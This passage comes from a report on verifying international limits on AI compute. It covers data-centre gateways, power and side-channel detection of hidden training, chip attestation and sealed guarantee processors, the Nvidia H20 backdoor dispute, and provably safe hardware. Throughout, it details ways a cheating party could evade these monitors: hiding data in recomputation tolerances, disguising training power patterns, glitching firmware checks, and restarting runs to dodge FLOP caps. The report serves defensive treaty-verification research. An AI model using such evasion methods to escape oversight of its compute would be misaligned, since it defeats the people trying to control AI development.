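- **Physical control of the site.** Guards, cameras and inspections have to rule out any other route for information, such as a hidden cable, a radio signal, the power lines or a person carrying a disk.
- **Their own equipment.** Each side has to protect its processors from the other's hackers and from tampering in the supply chain.
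- **The secure facility.** It raises the same worries about leaks and rigged results as any trusted cluster for re-runs.
- **A complete list of sites.** A reader of the working draft raised the problem of undeclared data centres, which the author called very important but left out of scope.

Some information could also leak out in the declared answers, hidden in the small differences allowed between an answer and its re-run. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making re-runs match exactly would stop most of the leak, so the gateway's value depends heavily on whether exact matching works for the largest models.

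The other leaks through the gateway are much smaller. For example, an operator could send out about a kilobit a day by choosing when its equipment appears to fail. That is too little to smuggle out a model but more than enough to report the result of an experiment, since a company that secretly compared two training methods would need only one bit to indicate which was better. Cankaya and colleagues accept that they cannot block every bit, and say inspectors need other ways to detect the hidden work.

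The working draft is more optimistic, because a government cheating in secret would have to evade every layer of monitoring every time. But the government could first rehearse its attack on a copy of the equipment. A failed check also would not prove cheating, since a software bug or a cosmic ray can change a hash. The two sides would need an agreed procedure for telling faults from violations, and the draft leaves much of that to politicians.

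Training is harder to monitor this way than serving customers, because a gateway at the edge of a site doesn't copy the data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could tap the internal links, but these carry so much data that inspectors would probably have to sample it. Baker and colleagues add that tapping every link between chips would require redesigning the hardware around them.

In June 2026 the gateway was only a design, although most of its parts existed. Other engineers had built devices that clean traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of taps to record trades. A simulation by Cankaya and colleagues ran at about 39 megabits a second. They expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

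### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Electricity use can provide evidence of work whose results never leave the site. Every operation takes energy, so the total energy limits how much computing the chips can have done, and inspectors can measure it without using the operator's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tight this limit is. They write a chip's power as

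P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes, and P₀ is the power that goes on everything else. The difficulty is that r varies enormously. On an Nvidia A100 it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even for one common 16-bit format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19. Inspectors have to allow for the highest plausible value, and if the declared work takes less energy than that, the difference could power hidden work.

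Suppose the declared work uses a fraction h of the chip's capacity. The hidden work that a meter cannot rule out, also as a fraction of capacity, is then at most

β = h(r_max − r_min)/r_hidden + ΔP₀/(r_hidden F_max).

Here r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could take, ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the other power, and F_max is the chip's top speed in the declared format. In the worst case h is 0.42. With r_hidden at 0.51 picojoules, ΔP₀ at 41 watts and F_max at 312 trillion operations a second, β is 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16. β can exceed 1 because hidden work could use a format that runs twice as fast as the declared one. A power meter therefore could not rule out more hidden work than the chip could do at top speed in its declared format.

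That figure assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once, so perhaps no real program could reach it. But the researchers also ran pairs of programs that used the same total energy, and in one pair the dishonest program hid work equal to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity.

Inspectors could reduce β to 0.34 by re-running the declared work to measure its energy use, but only if they also knew the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking that from outside is ready for use. The lowest figure, 0.059, further depends on the hidden work resembling the parts of a language model that the researchers measured. If 0.059 held for a site with 100,000 H100s, inspectors still could not rule out 10²⁶ hidden operations over about six and a half months, or 10²⁴ over two days, from the meter readings. A real meter would probably do worse, because the researchers read the energy from the A100's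 own counter, while readings from a meter on the supply cable would also include the energy used by cooling and power conversion.

### The rhythm of training

Power data may be more useful for showing what kind of work the chips are doing. When many chips train a model together, they repeat a cycle about once a second, calculating at high power and then using less while they exchange results. Serving customers doesn't produce this regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for the cycle in a whole site's power use and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. The program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

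Only one of the eight disguises they tried, making the training steps extremely irregular, hid most of the five-minute samples (up to 73 per cent). Over a full day, the program still detected at least 87 per cent of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In small experiments, models trained this way also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same loss. A government with plenty of spare chips might accept the extra computation, but inspectors would then have more days to catch its training run.

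All the detection rates come from simulated power data. At a real site, the electrical equipment might smooth out the beat, and other machines with a regular cycle could set off the alarm. The simulations also left out reinforcement learning, which may have a different rhythm. Even a correct detection shows only that training took place, not how much or whether the agreement allowed it.

A probe on an individual chip gives much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the power cables of an H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on previously unseen models.

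They then disguised training in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. To test the program on unfamiliar disguises, they trained it on three and tried it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 per cent of samples for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the hardest one. Adding a rule to detect a brief dip in power when the model's weights changed raised that to at least 98 per cent. But the researchers wrote the rule after seeing the poor results, and inspectors might not have that opportunity.

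### Learning only the declared work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to avoid having to anticipate disguises by using a detector that learned only what declared work looks like and flagged everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 with a similar coil. The declared work was a language model of just 168 million weights reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The detector judged five-second samples of current, starting a new one every second when it ran continuously, and raised an alarm if it flagged three out of five successive samples.

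| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Training under five kinds of disguise | Flagged at least 99.9% of samples |
| Declared work: generating answers | Wrongly flagged 0.6% of samples |
| Declared work: sitting idle | Wrongly flagged 0.1% of samples |
| 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference | Detected all of them, typically within 3 seconds |
| Continuous monitoring of declared work | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |

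The false-alarm figure is uncertain because the chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours. It generated answers for less than half an hour, so the true rate during that work could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 separately monitored chips. Inspectors would probably have to ignore single alarms and look for many chips raising them at once, which a large training run should cause. Kimpson tested only one chip, so nobody knows how well that would work.

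The detector also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson used only recordings of the chip generating answers, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip sat idle. Inspectors would notice that, but other faults gave no such warning. With one badly chosen set of recordings, the detector missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm on the declared work in the test. Recordings that contained some training could also stop it from detecting training. An operator would have a motive to spoil the recordings, so inspectors would have to supervise how they were made and regularly test the alarm with known training. They would also need recordings from several days, because a check based on a few minutes from one session flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

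An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. During undeclared work unrelated to AI, the alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time. That suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything. But a commercial site runs far more than three kinds of work, and Kimpson did not test the method with more. The tests also did not include the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect, or an operator who adapted its disguises to the detector.

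### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid

Amodo hosted the H200 for both of these studies. It is also building a pilot that puts network taps on a rack of H200s and checks recorded inference by re-running it with the DiFR method. Its other work covers packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes. In a memory wipe, a machine fills its memory with random data and quickly answers questions about that data, which shows that it has no room left for a hidden model. Amodo's description of the pilot includes no results, so the measurements from its equipment described here are only of power and do not test the taps.

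Another start-up, Lucid Computing, is setting up a testbed inside a government-funded research institute in Europe. Its announcement, *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, describes two servers with eight H100 chips each. Lucid will try to verify where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute will supply a red team to attack the system, following a test plan that Lucid does not write or see in advance. The results will be public even if the system fails. The announcement gives targets but no results.

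One target is to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent on standard H100 benchmarks. Meeting it would show that the estimate works for known programs, but would be little evidence that it works when an operator chooses programs to make the power readings misleading. In that case, Kimpson and colleagues found a gap of at least 41 per cent on an A100. The red team's attacks on the power readings should therefore be more informative than the benchmark.

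Lucid's system also uses security features inside the processors, so it does not test outside monitoring alone. It keeps measurements of network traffic but not the contents, which protects customers but leaves inspectors less to re-run. Lucid plans to develop recomputation separately during the 18-month project. It also offers researchers free space in a Californian data centre to test monitoring equipment. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists only one installed cabinet there, however, and does not guarantee any AI chips.

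According to Lucid Computing, Amodo's review of the field rates the security of re-run servers, the installation of taps, and physical security as "not on track", and found that red-team testing of recomputation had not begun. Lucid hopes to change that, but describes its system as "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to scale it from 16 chips to 100,000, and Lucid expects the hardest part to be the number of devices and making sure each is installed correctly.

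## Chips that report on themselves or refuse to run

Inspectors outside a data centre can only infer what the chips are doing. The chips handle every instruction and piece of data, so some proposals would have them produce the evidence. A chip could sign a report of what it is running, or stop working when its owner breaks a rule. In both cases a state would rely on hardware that its rival owns and may have designed.

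### How a chip signs a report

Remote attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what software it is running. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, from a British research funding agency, describes it as proof, made with a hidden key, that genuine hardware has loaded specified software. On Nvidia's H100 it works roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private key into the chip. It vouches for the matching public key.
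2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature from the manufacturer, and does not load firmware that lacks one.
3. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hashes with its private key. It usually also signs a random number from the verifier, so that the owner cannot send an old report again.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software it has approved.

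Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, which hides code and data from the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system. Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who want to run private work on someone else's computer.

A report on the software alone reveals little about training, because an ordinary training program can run on forbidden data. The company EQTY Lab is working on a fuller record, which Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe in *Part II* of a three-part study of AI hardware. The processors' built-in keys sign a list of the software present at the start and a temporary key, which then signs all the code and data loaded later. If the developer gives an auditor its full logs, the auditor can check them against the signatures.

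The verifier still has to trust that the key is secret, that the manufacturer has not vouched for fake chips, and that the chip calculates the hashes correctly. Even then, a hash is useful only to someone who knows what the software does. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out that if a state forces a cloud company to install a compromised version, an unexplained hash doesn't help customers, who need a way to audit the software itself.

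Attestation also does not stop an owner from running other software and sending no report. Inspectors could treat a registered chip that sends no reports as suspicious, but the chip would keep working.

### When the owner is the suspect

Researchers have repeatedly broken commercial secure enclaves when they had physical access to the machine. Under a treaty, the party being monitored owns the chips and always has that access. An owner who extracts a chip's key can sign false reports that the chip is running permitted software. As of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its enclaves could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

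Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. A company trying to avoid a rule would mostly look for software flaws. A well-funded group might measure a chip's power use to work out its key, or disturb its voltage to make it skip a check. A state has laboratories that can open a chip and rewire it under a microscope. Ansari argues that even a state could not do this to thousands of chips, and worries more that a state might plant a flaw at the factory that affects a whole production run.

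If every chip has its own key, an owner who wants to hide the work of 10,000 chips has to break into all of them. That is a convincing obstacle when each break-in requires microscopic surgery, but other attacks are easier to repeat. Petrie and Aarne describe one in which the attacker installs altered firmware and briefly disturbs the voltage as the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that an unprotected chip accepts it. A flaw in the enclave's software could be even worse, because the owner might exploit it on every chip without opening any.

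Petrie and Aarne therefore think enclaves could be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a large effort to break them. For use between rival states, they see enclaves as a stopgap that would need support from seals, other sensors and intelligence agencies.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design called FlexHEG. Each AI chip and its memory would sit inside a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor that checks or enforces rules on the chip's use. The processor could confirm, for example, that a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. The same hardware could also block work that broke a rule.

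The second processor is there because nobody outside Nvidia can fully audit an Nvidia chip, which has tens of billions of transistors and a secret design. A guarantee processor could be much smaller and slower, and its designers could publish everything about it. In the version that Petrie and Aarne think most robust, all data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which would therefore not have to rely on the AI chip's own reports of what it sent and received.

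The guarantee processor would also have to check what the chip calculates. The owner's software would declare each operation, and the guarantee processor would recompute small, randomly chosen parts of the results. Petrie and Aarne want it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, enough to check one of the chip's 192 processing units.

The guarantee processor would also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it, which would limit the size of a cluster. Encrypting everything on an H100's fast links to nearby chips would take computation equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's capacity, though dedicated circuits could do this instead. The network card is a promising place for the guarantee processor because data centres can already swap in another company's card, as Amazon does in some of its Nvidia systems.

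The enclosure protects both processors. Its walls could contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation or sudden changes in temperature. A battery would keep the sensors running if the owner cut the power. If the sensors detected an intrusion, the system would erase the keys, so the chip could no longer sign reports.

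Chips that block forbidden uses need a stronger response to tampering than chips that only report them. If the chips only report, the enclosure just has to show evidence of tampering, since an owner who wants to cheat secretly has to avoid leaving any. Seals and cameras might be enough. But an owner who no longer cares about being caught could open the enclosures, remove the guarantee processors and use the chips freely. To prevent that, the enclosure has to destroy the AI chip before the owner can get at it. Petrie and Aarne suggest a burst of high voltage from charged capacitors, or tiny switches throughout the chip that permanently change its circuits. A more experimental option is nanothermite, which burns hot enough to ruin the chip.

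Cooling and repairs make it harder to seal chips against tampering. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through a wall meant to keep out tools. Sealing a whole rack would be simpler than sealing each chip, but nobody could open it for repairs. If each chip had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 would have about a 52 per cent chance of at least one failure in that year. The manufacturer could include spare chips, at extra cost.

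Companies already make enclosures of this kind for small devices that store cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four such devices had the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard, and nobody had publicly broken them. They still think a state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, though they cannot say how much each one would cost to defeat. That cost matters because an owner would have to break into thousands.

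### Counting operations across many chips

A FlexHEG rule might, for example, cap total FLOP. Each guarantee processor could count the operations on its own chip, but training a large model uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If every chip added the totals it received to its own, the chips would count the same work many times.

Petrie and Aarne's solution is for each guarantee processor to keep a separate entry for every chip that could have contributed to its data. It sends this log along with any data it sends. When data arrive with a log M, the receiving processor updates its own log L by taking the larger figure for each chip i:

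L(i) ← max(L(i), M(i)).

The total is then the sum of the entries, ΣL(i). Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back:

| Step | Log of the chip that now has the data | Total from the log | Total from a single running count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B receives the result and does 1,000 more | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
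| A receives B's result | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

The running count is wrong at the last step because A adds B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000. With the log, A checks that its own entry is unchanged and adds only B's entry.

Each entry needs about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips usually exchange. Before a new job, the owner would turn the chips off long enough to clear their memory. Each chip would then start again with a new identity and a count of zero.

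An owner could evade the cap by stopping a run just below it, saving the model, restarting the chips and loading the model back in as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processors would record a hash of all data from outside. They could require an auditor to confirm where the data came from, or accept only data whose hash someone had registered at least three months earlier. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month delay, an owner would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in ten stages. The delay would also slow honest developers who used new data, unless an auditor approved the data first.

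The logs would include some computation that simpler caps miss. If all the chips had guarantee processors, a model's log would cover practice tasks that other chips ran for its reinforcement learning, and the computation behind any larger model it was distilled from. But the final model's log might omit work that produced nothing the developer kept, such as failed attempts at a task.

All of this also depends on counting each chip's operations correctly. The H100 already has counters for this, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a treaty, because Nvidia designed them to find faults and firmware can access them. Power readings are too imprecise, so the guarantee processor would probably have to check the operations directly.

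### Changing the rules

A fixed cap would soon be out of date, so the guarantee processor has to accept new rules that neither the owner nor any single government can write alone. Petrie and Aarne propose that it store the public keys of n parties and accept an update only if at least k of them have signed it. The processor would hash the new software, check each signature against the stored keys and count each party once. If four of five governments had to sign, no government could change the rules alone, but any two could block a change. Adjusting a cap within an agreed range could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole program. An update could also change who signs future updates.

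If the chips only report, owners can choose whether to install an update, because each report identifies the rules it refers to. But owners could avoid a new rule they disliked on chips that enforce the rules by refusing to install it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip should stop working unless it is updated regularly, perhaps every three months.

That would give whoever signs the updates a great deal of power over the owner. To limit it, the designers could guarantee a minimum level of use that no update could take away, such as running the chip at reduced speed. But if someone found a security flaw in the part of the chip that guarantees this minimum, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation. The level would also be hard to choose, because a generous minimum would make the rules easy to ignore, while a very low one would do little to reassure a country whose hospitals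 and banks used the chips.

### What engineers have built

Most of the parts that exist produce reports, while most of the parts needed for blocking are still proposals.

| Part | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in keys, signed firmware and attestation on the H100 | Reporting | On sale, designed for cloud customers |
| Enclaves covering large groups of AI chips | Reporting | Not available in April 2025; Nvidia had suggested it would add support for several chips |
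| Signed records of training | Reporting | In development in April 2025 |
| Enclosures that erase their keys | Protecting reports or rules | On sale for small security devices |
| Guarantee processor that measures a chip's power | Reporting | Prototype |
| Guarantee processor that sees all data and counts FLOP | Reporting or blocking | Proposal |
| Enclosure that destroys an AI chip | Blocking | Proposal |

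Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-step scale, from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". Attestation based on existing commercial features is rated "near-term". Attestation that could withstand a state with physical access is rated "requires R&D", as are FLOP counting on the chip, FlexHEG reports and built-in off-switches. According to Ansari, nobody had manufactured the FlexHEG design or tested it against physical attacks as of April 2026.

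Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely. They estimated that if the system was easy to add to existing hardware, an outside team with $10 million to $100 million might get a version into data centres in two to four years. If chip designers had to build it in, they expected chips with the system to replace those without it at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began. An early version would probably detect tampering without destroying the chip, so it could report on the chip's use more reliably than it could block that use.

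### Relying on a chip that a rival made

Even a perfect enclosure would not help if the hardware inside had been compromised when it was designed or made. The verifier needs to know that the guarantee processor cannot sign false reports for its maker's government, and the owner needs to know that it cannot leak secrets or shut down the data centre in a crisis. If one side designs and makes the processor alone, the other has reason to distrust it.

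Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and letting each side compare it with scans of randomly chosen processors. If a factory had altered one processor in a hundred, scanning 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. A flaw in the shared design would be in every sample, but inspectors might not recognise it. The processor therefore has to be simple, although nuclear arms control researchers took decades to make even simple electronics that both sides could trust.

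Another option is to use FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. A factory that wants to sabotage one cannot be sure where a given function will sit, especially if each chip uses a different but equivalent layout. Each enclosure could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would compare results and follow the majority. The drawback is that each added supplier, if compromised, might be able to interfere with the chip.

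Governments could also stop relying on the manufacturer to vouch for the keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each government monitoring production publish its own list of the processors' public keys, so that anyone could compare the lists. Someone would still have to watch the factory closely enough to know that the keys belonged to processors that report accurately.

The Trustless Computing Association, a Geneva-based non-profit founded in 2015, has a detailed proposal for monitoring a factory. The association worked mainly on certifying secure computers until March 2023 and later convened the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, according to its *Towards a Global Governance of AI and Digital Communications*. Its *Trustless Computing Certification Body* describes a new intergovernmental organisation that would set standards for secure devices and certify them. One planned product, Seevik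 Controls, would handle critical functions in AI systems, such as access, compliance and firmware updates. The association's *Trustless Computing Paradigms* would require every critical part, from processor design to manufacture, to have either "extreme verification relative to complexity" or close supervision by citizens.

The Trustless Computing Association's *TCCB Fab* explains how this would work in a chip factory. Even a small factory has more than 1,000 staff and typically 800 or more production steps, including dozens where nobody could detect sabotage afterwards. The factory would therefore make all the sensitive chips in one continuous batch lasting a few days or weeks. Technicians and at least five randomly chosen citizens, whom the organisers would train and pay, would watch around the clock. They would have their own sensors and copies of the factory's quality-control data, and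 could publish photographs and videos of the process. The Association argues that building a new factory for €200 million to €4 billion would help little, because someone would still have to monitor it.

The Association prefers older European factories, which use simpler processes and have fewer trade secrets to protect. They might be suitable for making a small guarantee processor, but would not be for a frontier AI chip, and possibly not for a fast network card. Putting the guarantee processor on the AI chip would make it harder to tamper with, but both governments would have to watch production at a plant like TSMC's, where companies guard their designs. Citizen-witnesses might prevent a secret deal between the technicians, but they would probably not notice a subtle change to a circuit.

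The certification body has made little visible progress towards AI hardware. According to the Trustless Computing Association's *Our Journey*, the body was launched in preliminary form in 2021, and the start-up developing compliant systems closed in September 2023. The Association had built a proof-of-concept mobile device. Its plan would give governments lawful access to certified systems under strict safeguards. A state worried about hidden access to its AI data centres might see this as the access the certificate was supposed to rule out.

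*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* avoids the problem by using separate equipment for each side, as the Secure Gateway Device does. Its design never relies on seals or signing keys as the only protection against tampering. This makes it better for an early agreement, but it needs guards and inspectors at every site, whereas sealed chips could in principle report from anywhere.

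### The dispute over backdoors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), the regulator asserted that the chip's tracking and remote shutdown technologies amounted to a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to get in. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) also mentioned that some American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

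Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial the following week in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) linked the post to the summons. Reber also argued against adding such features. He said a built-in off-switch would be a single point of failure that hackers or hostile states could learn to use, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

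His historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with the system, and the government's access made users trust it less.

The denial did not end the dispute, and in December 2025 The National (2025) cited media reports that China had blocked H20 imports because of the investigation. Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to oppose controls that would frighten its customers, but that does not make its security argument wrong, since an off-switch in millions of chips would be a very attractive target for attackers.

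Petrie and colleagues published their design in April 2025, before the dispute, but it addresses some of Nvidia's objections. The hardware would be open to inspection, so the controls would not be secret. The circuits that respond to tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. Either the chip's owner alone or a group of states could set the rules.

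These answers deal better with secrecy than with the single point of failure. Requiring several governments to sign an update makes it harder for one of them to abuse the system, but a flaw in the guarantee processor's software could let an attacker bypass the signatures. If every AI chip used the same open design, the same flaw might disable all of them. Publishing the design would help both honest researchers and attackers find such flaws.

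In its post, Nvidia accepted optional software that the user controls, such as tools for monitoring performance, but it has since begun requiring some overseas cloud companies to run its location software. A chip that only signed reports, and only when its owner asked, would be closer to what Nvidia had accepted and would have no off-switch for a rival to seize. But China's regulator had complained about tracking as well as shutdown, so such a chip would also need a design that Beijing could inspect.

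## Hardware that runs only what is proven safe

The most ambitious plan for controlling hardware would have AI chips run only programs that have a mathematical proof of their safety. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that only this approach can guarantee human control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They reason that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

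The plan relies on formal verification, which means proving that a program or machine meets a precise description of what it should do, called a specification. Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a proof that it will meet a given specification when run. George Necula proposed it in the 1990s for fairly modest guarantees about how programs handle data. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that runs only proof-carrying code. They also propose provable contracts, in which secure hardware permits an action only when given a proof that the action meets a specification. These extend smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that complete a transaction automatically once certain conditions hold. Provable contracts would also govern physical devices such as drones, DNA synthesisers and GPUs, the type of processor that includes most AI chips. "Meta-contracts" would set the rules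 for changing other contracts, for example by a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make its DNA and releases the virus from drones. If the hardware ran only what was proven safe, the chips would not run an uncertified AI, the synthesiser would not make the DNA, and the drones would not take off. Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them. They compare the system to drug regulation, except that the hardware would enforce the rules.

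### From a rule to permission to run

Suppose several governments agree that no training program may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A GPU could apply the rule in four steps:

1. The governments write the rule as a specification: whatever its input, the program must stop after at most 10²⁴ operations. They install this in the GPU along with a small program that checks proofs.
2. The developer's AI writes a training program that runs for exactly 1,000,000 steps. The sizes of the tables it multiplies limit each step to 10¹⁸ operations.
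3. The AI writes a proof. Let T(k) be the total number of operations after k steps, so that T(0) = 0. If T(k) ≤ k × 10¹⁸, the next step adds at most 10¹⁸, so T(k + 1) ≤ (k + 1) × 10¹⁸. The limit therefore holds after every step, and T(1,000,000) ≤ 10²⁴.
4. The GPU checks every line of the proof, and confirms that it is about this exact program and ends with the installed rule. Only then does it run the program.

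If the developer changes the number of steps to 2,000,000, the same argument shows only that T ≤ 2 × 10²⁴, and the GPU does not run the program. A real proof would be much longer, because it would have to derive the limit on each step from the program's individual instructions. But it would not have to grow with the length of the training run, because the argument is the same for ten steps or a million. A zero-knowledge proof of training, by contrast, shows what a program did and takes more work the longer the program ran.

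As with the FlexHEG cap, a developer could evade this rule by saving the model and running the program again, so the GPU would also need a reliable record of the model's history.

### Why nobody has to trust the proof's author

Each line of a formal proof must be an accepted axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. A checker looks at the lines one by one, so checking time grows only in proportion to the proof's length. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker of just 300 lines of code for Metamath, a formal language that can express all of mainstream mathematics.

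Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If there were ten choices for each line, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ candidates for a 100-line proof, though checking any one of them would take only 100 steps. Splitting the problem into parts makes the search much smaller. With two choices per line, there are about 10³⁰ candidates for a 100-line proof, but only about 2 × 10¹⁵ in total if two 50-line halves can be searched separately.

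Even an unreliable AI can do this search. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it does not matter if a language model makes things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The same applies to a hostile AI. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

Omohundro has since argued that people could safely use answers from an AI they distrust, running in a country they distrust, as long as they check the proofs themselves. Two rival governments could each write their own checker, which would make checking nearly as trustless as recomputing a hash. They would still have to agree on the rule and trust that the GPU runs the checker and acts on the result.

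Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is necessary. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. But the theorem does not limit how long the proof might be. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory has 2 to the power of 640 billion possible states, so a proof that went through them one by one would be far too long to write down. A system could therefore be safe even though nobody could ever produce the proof. Omohundro's answer is to design systems from the start to have manageable proofs.

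### Putting the rules on a blockchain

*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) also draws on smart contracts, but relies on the blockchain itself to govern advanced AI. A blockchain, or distributed ledger, is a record that many computers keep jointly. They must agree on each new block of entries, and each block contains a hash of the one before. Altering an old entry therefore changes all the later hashes, so the altered copy no longer matches the others.

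Carlson proposes eleven safety measures, called "axioms". They include licences for using AI technology, identity codes for hardware and software, an audit trail, and ethical rules that nobody can alter or delete. Offenders would lose access to society's resources. Smart contracts would apply the rules automatically, because AI might develop too fast for people to supervise. For example, several existing AI systems might have to agree through the blockchain before anyone could unlock the next generation.

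The useful part for an international agreement is a shared record that no party can alter alone. If dozens of countries kept a chip registry this way, none of them could quietly delete 10,000 chips from it, and they would not need to trust a central office. Two governments could get much the same benefit by regularly exchanging signed hashes of the registry.

But a blockchain cannot show whether an entry was true when it was recorded, or constrain machines outside it. A chip in a secret data centre would run a forbidden program whatever the ledger contained. Storing an ethical rule permanently doesn't make an AI follow it, either. Engineers could build chips that stop working without a valid entry on the ledger, but then enforcement would depend on the chips. Carlson concedes that some cases have no solution, such as when an attacker already has the means to do harm.

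### Whether anyone can specify harm

A DNA synthesiser can require proof that a sequence is harmless only if someone has defined harm mathematically. Critics of provable safety think biology is nowhere near such a definition. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, compares requesting such a proof to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". To predict what a new virus would do to a person, scientists might have to simulate an entire body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

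Omohundro replies that he wants something much simpler. Anyone with a few thousand dollars can buy a synthesiser with no controls on what it makes. A provable contract could restrict it to sequences signed by a biosafety authority, and engineers would only have to prove that the lock works. This is a sensible goal, but the proof would not show that the sequences were safe. The authority would have to judge that, and could get it wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro also hoped for AI that provably never invents bioweapons, which a lock on a synthesiser does not achieve.

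The problem arises even in software. A programmer can prove that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, but proving that it never harms another system would require knowing that system's undiscovered flaws. In an AI treaty, the rules that are easiest to prove compliance with, such as a cap on FLOP, are therefore only loosely related to danger. A rule against dangerous abilities would be closer to what governments want, but nobody knows how to write it as a specification.

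### Whether the model matches the machine

A proof applies to a mathematical model of a machine, and the real machine may behave differently. Engineers used formal verification on the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission will fail.

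Omohundro himself gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which someone reads the same memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells. The usual digital model of a chip leaves out this effect, so a proof based on that model does not rule it out. He proposes modelling the underlying electronics as well, stating any remaining assumptions openly, and calculating limits on the chance of failure. He points out that engineers already use imperfect models to build bridges that last for centuries.

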